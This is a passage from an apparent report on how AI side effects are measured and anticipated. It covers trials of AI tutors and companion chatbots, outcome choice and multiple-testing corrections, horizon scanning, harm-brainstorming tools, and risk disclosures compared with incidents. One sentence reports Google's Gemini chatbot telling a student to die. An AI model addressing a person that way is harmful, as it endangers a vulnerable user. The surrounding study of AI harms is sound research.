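| AI tool | One assistant, which most instructors left in its default mode of answering directly | Tools designed by each instructor |
| Unit randomised | 30 instructors | 55 classes |
| Outcome | Final course grades | Supervised exams without AI |
| Effect | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course | +0.32 SD |

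Li and colleagues have the stronger design because using earlier terms removes steady differences between instructors, such as strict marking. However, they excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the exams. They hadn't anticipated this problem, so they hadn't registered the exclusion rule in advance. The individual scores also left out students in the AI classes who withheld consent. Class averages, which included everyone, gave a smaller gain of 0.26 SD. The trial can't show what happens over several years because every instructor in the waiting group introduced AI the next time they taught.

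Both results can be right, since the tools and outcomes were so different. Just making a tutor available may achieve little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that 96% of pupils tried the AI tutor Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it messages on only a third of the days they practised. Their gains were similar to those from the same practice website without AI. Neither university trial supports a general claim about how AI affects learning, and the evidence that an optional assistant causes large losses is weak.

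### Chatbots and loneliness

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

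The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less contact with others. But because they chose how much to use it, they may have differed from the other participants from the start, like the keen pupils who used Goblins. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

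*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. It found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships.

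With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A smaller effect could still matter if hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Three weeks is also a short time for people to lose touch with friends, and ten minutes a day is far less than some people spend with a companion. The trials give little reason to expect that brief daily use makes most people much lonelier, but they don't establish what happens to heavy users over several years.

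### Choosing what to measure

All of these studies required someone to choose an outcome to measure. Budzyń and colleagues could look for lost skill because they had thought of it and because medical records showed how many adenomas the doctors had found. If AI had also made the doctors less patient with nervous people, the adenoma detection rate would not have shown it.

A poor choice of measure can hide a serious harm. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients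 had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care, apparently as a stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because of unequal access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed few problems. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with how ill patients were. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

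Grades can mislead in a similar way. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes Hausman and colleagues' study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. After ChatGPT came out, average grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work, relative to other courses. Hausman and colleagues think students were using AI in place of their own effort, not learning more. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by grades alone would have recorded a benefit. Final grades are also a weak measure in the Maryland trial, since students in either group could have used ChatGPT for their homework.

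### The cost of measuring more

One remedy is to record many outcomes, including some that nobody expects to change. Pedersen and colleagues took their data from a national registry that covers outcomes such as sedation, pain and the length of each examination. Someone who suspects a new side effect can search a registry like this without starting another trial, although the data may be incomplete. More than half of the patients in the Norwegian study hadn't returned the pain questionnaire. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work without it. Working without AI would preserve doctors' skills and provide the data needed to detect a decline.

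Testing many outcomes produces more false alarms, just as monitoring many harms does. With 20 independent outcomes tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the system has no effect. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at 5% or less by dividing the significance level by the number of outcomes. The table shows how much harder the correction makes it to detect a real effect in a study that would have 80% power with a single outcome.

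| Outcomes tested | Significance level for each | Power with the same number of people | People needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | Original number |
| 5 | 0.01 | 59% | 1.5 times as many |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% | 1.9 times as many |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% | 2.4 times as many |

With 20 outcomes and no extra participants, the study would miss a real effect on any one outcome more often than it found it. The Bonferroni correction can also change whether a published result counts as significant. Li and colleagues measured learning, engagement and satisfaction, so the corrected threshold would be 0.05/3, or 0.017. Their p-value for learning was 0.019, which would not be significant at that threshold. If they had chosen learning in advance as the one outcome that would decide whether the tools worked, they wouldn't need the correction.

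Researchers looking for leads can use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. They then find the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and flag it and all the smaller ones. If the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the rest are above 0.05, this method flags three outcomes while Bonferroni flags one. Researchers can also search half of the data for anything unusual, then test only the most striking differences in the other half. This allows a wide search, but each half contains fewer people, which reduces power.

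None of these methods can test an outcome that nobody recorded, so it helps to ask participants open questions. Li and colleagues asked students what they disliked about the AI tools and interviewed the instructors who used them. About 4% of the 1,157 students who answered raised concerns about relying on AI too much. Six of the 25 instructors noticed changes in how students used human help, and one reported fewer emails and visits to office hours. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than other students in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. These remarks don't prove that AI tutors reduce contact with teachers, but a later trial could test this by counting visits to office hours.

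## Horizon scanning for effects that have not yet appeared

An outcome study can start only when people are using a system and somebody has thought of an outcome to measure. Horizon scanning, unlike the Good–Turing estimate, is an attempt to name new kinds of harm in advance. It produces a list of possibilities, which takes little effort to write but is difficult to check.

### How a scan works

Organisers usually go through six steps:

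1. Set the scope: which technology, which people and how many years ahead.
2. Collect varied sources, such as research papers, news, patents, complaints and interviews.
3. Pick out early signs, such as one odd case or a new habit among a few users.
4. Have a panel rate how likely and how important each possible effect is.
5. Rank the effects and decide which to investigate or prepare for.
6. Return later to check which of them appeared and what the list left out.

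Many organisers use the Delphi method for the fourth step. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior members over the others. A Delphi study need not aim for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a version called a policy Delphi to examine the tensions experts see in European AI governance.

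*A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education* (Beard, Roehrick and colleagues) used a related method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Twenty-seven British and American experts submitted 72 issues. Each expert privately scored some of the issues, discussed them with the others, and then privately scored all 72. The organisers combined the second scores and kept 14 issues. Unlike a standard Delphi study, this method lets the experts talk to each other, but it doesn't push them to agree.

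The organisers removed problems that already had wide attention. Some of the remaining 14 are quite specific, such as "shadow curricula" (what students learn from AI without their teachers' knowledge) and AI companions that become a student's main educational relationship.

Combining panellists' scores can give a good idea a low rank. Suppose nine panellists rate an issue 2 out of 10, and the tenth, the only one who has worked with the system, rates it 10. The average is 2.8, so the issue would rank below one that everyone rates 3. Organisers can reduce this problem by reporting the spread of scores and asking whoever gave the unusual score to explain it before the next round.

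A Delphi study can also rank known risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on which AI risks matter most and who should deal with them. The answers can help a government set priorities, but ranking risks is a different task from finding new ones.

### What official scans have raised

Canada's Drug Agency (2025), in its *2025 Watch List*, looked at AI in health care over the next five years. Staff searched medical literature, news and industry reports and consulted an advisory group. Patients, carers, clinicians, researchers, policy experts and people from industry then chose the final items at a workshop in November 2024. They named five technologies: AI for taking notes, training clinicians, diagnosis, treatment and remote monitoring. They also named five issues:

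- privacy and data security;
- liability and accountability;
- the availability, quality and bias of data;
- who owns and governs the data;
- environmental costs.

These are sensible concerns, but most were already familiar. Doctors' loss of skill is not among the five, although the report mentions that training may need to preserve critical thinking. The study of Polish endoscopists came out the same year.

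The advisory group had recommended working with broad categories of technology because the field was moving so fast. Even so, AI agents emerged as a new category during the scan, and Canada's Drug Agency acknowledges that the workshop had not considered them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its first public scan in June 2026. The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* imagines people letting AI agents, or "proxies", manage their money, and raises several possible side effects:

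- People may lose the ability to question an agent's choices, or to manage their money when the service fails.
- They may become attached to systems designed to keep their attention, not to improve their finances.
- A fault in a popular agent could cause thousands of bad transactions within seconds, or push a whole market in one direction.
- Products may become too complicated for anyone without an AI agent.
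- Firms may design misleading offers to fool the agents instead of the customers.

Some of these possible effects are specific enough to test now. For example, a researcher could ask several agents to choose between two loans, one with worse terms hidden behind wording written to appeal to an AI, and count how often each agent picks the worse loan.

Other scans are much more general. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and looked 12 months and five years ahead. One of its main messages is that gaps in governance are the dominant source of risk, a claim that it is hard to imagine any event disproving.

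### Stories by people likely to be affected

Experts may overlook effects outside their own experience, so some organisers ask the people a system would affect to write scenarios. An organiser might describe a planned hospital chatbot to patients, nurses and receptionists, and ask each to write about an ordinary day five years after the hospital starts using it. Analysts then mark every harm in the stories, note its cause, and look for harms that several writers describe.

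Writing a story about bias makes people describe a person, a decision and a consequence, details that a heading like "Bias" can leave out. Members of the public have raised harms, such as declining trust in institutions, that complement those on experts' lists. However, a vivid story isn't necessarily a likely one, and the writers can only imagine harms from what the organisers tell them about the system.

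*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes more structured versions. In the card game Judgement Call, players write reviews by imaginary users, such as a one-star review complaining about privacy. In a Futures Wheel, a group writes a trend in the centre of a page, agrees on its plausible direct effects, and adds the effects of those effects in two further rings. If the trend is that most teenagers use companion chatbots, a direct effect might be fewer arguments with friends, and a later effect might be less practice at making up after one.

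### Lists written with a language model

A language model can suggest possible side effects in seconds. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that takes a description of a planned AI system and generates examples of how its failures could harm different groups of people. Nine responsible AI professionals interviewed for the paper said the tool helped them find harms they believed they would otherwise have missed, but pointed out that somebody then has to review them all. They disagreed about whether to use the tool at the start or as a later check.

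Nine interviews can't show how much such a tool adds to unaided thinking. *Farsight* (2024) reports a better test. The tool it describes works alongside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It uses embeddings to compare the user's instructions with more than 3,000 reports from the AI Incident Database, and displays a warning if many are similar. A language model also suggests uses of the planned product, including high-stakes uses and misuses. The user can expand these into a tree from uses to the people affected to possible harms, and can edit, add or delete entries.

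The researchers recruited 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms of an email summariser. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three aids to use while considering a tool for detecting toxic text. The aids were Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight without the tree, and a written guide based on existing checklists. Finally, the participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

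People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first. The average rose by 3.0 among people who had used the simpler version and fell by 0.1 among those who had used the written guide. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gains, although each group had only 14 people. In a separate comparison, participants ended up with about four more harms when they used either version of Farsight than when they used the guide.

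Farsight also led more participants to start by considering who would use the product and how, whereas most had previously started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. It suggested, for example, that an employer might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, which most participants had not expected. One participant combined two of its suggestions and realised that hate groups might threaten moderators who removed their posts.

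The quality of the additional harms is less clear. Raters found no significant difference in how likely or severe they were, but the raters barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference. No one checked the lists against harms that later occurred, so the test measured only how many harms people could think of and doesn't show how many real ones they would catch.

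### Newer tools

Govers and colleagues tested AI help for whole teams in ten workshops with 54 people. Six workshops were about a companion chatbot and four were about a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Half of the workshops had an AI tool that could offer hints, sort ideas and find related incidents.

For the chatbot, teams with the tool listed 48% more impacts, but this count includes benefits and ways to prevent harm. (For the kidney system, the paper reports 22% more, though the counts in its table imply 41%.) The increase in risks was much smaller:

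| Planned system | Risks listed with AI help | Risks listed without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion chatbot | 96 | 80 | 20% more |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 10% more |

With only two or three workshops in each condition, one talkative team could account for differences of this size. Raters considered the chatbot risks proposed by AI-assisted teams more plausible, but not more novel. Govers and colleagues also observed that people tended to suggest systemic, slow-developing risks, whereas the AI mostly suggested failures of the model itself. If that pattern holds generally, these tools are weakest at finding the effects that incident reports also tend to miss.

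Participants who used the tool on the companion chatbot became less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. It could also be a side effect of the tool, because a team that has filled a board with risks and remedies may feel safer than it should. One participant noticed that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

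Researchers have also recently tried to make the suggestions more concrete or get more developers to read them. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that draw on recorded experience, including BLIP, which collects unwanted consequences of digital technology from online articles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses memorable stories of harm to interest developers who think that responsible AI, or RAI, doesn't apply to them. Such developers seem to be common. When Farsight's designers consulted six people with no expertise in RAI, none had ever thought about harms while writing instructions for a model.

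### Developers' lists and real incidents

Comparing lists of risks with recorded incidents gives some idea of what people fail to foresee. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined model cards, the pages where developers describe the models they publish on Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unchanged.

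The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining cards. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
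| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control over one's choices | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These two categories make up just over half of the incidents, so the developers' concerns were reasonable. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents, and both developers and researchers gave them little attention. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on how people choose to use a model.

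Researchers paid much more attention to social and economic harm than the news did. They may have noticed these harms early, since such harms develop slowly and journalists seldom report them as events, or they may have been wrong to worry. The incident data isn't enough to tell which.

The percentages measure how much developers emphasized a risk, which isn't quite the same as whether they foresaw it. A complete list needs to mention fraud only once, however many frauds occur. Many developers also copied their risk sections from those of other models, so one person's choice of words may appear thousands of times. And an entry can be too vague to be useful. One video model's card warned that the model "outputs realistic faces". This could cover the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but it would hardly have helped anyone prevent the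 scam.

The comparison also ignores dates. Some incidents happened before developers wrote their cards, and a warning written after an incident is not evidence of foresight.

### Companies' warnings to investors

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, does take dates into account. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The study compared these warnings with incidents in four steps:

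1. Combine the three main public databases, which gave 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.
2. Have a language model assign each incident to one of 24 types of risk and identify the company that provided or deployed the system.
3. Assign the AI risks in 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the same types.
4. Check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

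Only 1,901 incidents had company filings both before and after them. The company had disclosed the type of risk before the incident in 45% of these cases, only afterwards in 5%, and neither before nor after in 50%. Two incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet. Its filings covered the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

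Companies had disclosed the relevant type of harm in advance for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

A missing warning doesn't prove that nobody at the company foresaw the harm, because managers may have decided that it wouldn't matter to investors. Harm to news sites in another country, for example, may cost the company nothing.

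A disclosed risk is also weak evidence that a company foresaw an incident. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a sentence about the company's AI in general. To see how many matches would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. After shuffling, system failures matched an earlier warning 54% of the time, not far below the 62% in the real data. Most of the apparent foresight about system failures could therefore come from companies that warn about many things. Harms to society matched 29% of the time after shuffling but only 1% in the real data, so chance doesn't explain why companies leave them out.

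The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad types instead of 24, the share missed falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, it falls to 26%.

The share missed dropped from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, but they have also added many more warnings. The share of large US companies naming AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, so the study can't show how well these two leading developers anticipated their own incidents.

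### Lists that rule nothing out

Neither study tests horizon scanning directly, since developers and company lawyers wrote these lists for other purposes. But both show how easily a vague list can seem to have predicted later events. The largest public collection of AI risks now combines 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, so almost any future incident will resemble one of them.

Defenders of scanning can reply that a scan is meant to suggest what to look into, and that missing a serious harm is worse than investigating a few imaginary ones. This is a fair reason to start with a long list. But a team with time to test only ten possibilities has to choose which ten, so scanners rank their lists.

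Precision and recall together can show whether a list is selective or just long enough to include almost everything. Suppose a scan names 20 effects that might appear within five years. Five of them appear, and so do five important effects that weren't on the list. The scan's precision is 5/20, or 25%, and its recall is 5/10, or 50%. A list of 1,000 vague entries might have a recall of nearly 100%, but its precision would be too low for anyone to act on the list. The judges should decide what counts as a match before they see which effects appeared, and should compare the result with chance, as *Whose Risks Count?* does.

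### Panels that think alike

People who agree to spend several days discussing the future of AI probably think that AI is important. Beard and colleagues noticed that none of their 27 participants disagreed, even as a devil's advocate. Anonymous scoring can stop panel members from copying each other, but it can't add a view that none of them holds.

Organisers can invite sceptics, people from other countries and people who would be affected by a system but don't use it. They can also publish low-ranked issues that one member scored very highly. A language model can suggest issues a panel has missed, but it may reduce variety if everyone uses the same few models. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* surveyed 167 practitioners and found that most already use AI to scan for signs of change.

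### Scans that nobody scores

Few organisations go back to check how accurate their scans were, and many scans contain little that could be checked. The FCA describes its report as "not a set of predictions", and the UN board says its scan is not predictive either. They can reasonably argue that a good warning may lead people to prevent the harm, which will make the warning look wrong, as in Merton's self-defeating prediction.

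Scanners could deal with much of this problem by recording what anyone did about each warning. They could also state each item as an event that either happens by a set date or doesn't, and have the panel give it a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a panel that averages above 0.25 over many items has added nothing.

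The Brier score covers only listed effects, so the organisers also need to record the effects they missed. Canada's Drug Agency publishes a new watch list every year, and each edition could begin by scoring an earlier one. AI agents would be the first entry under "missed" in the 2025 list.
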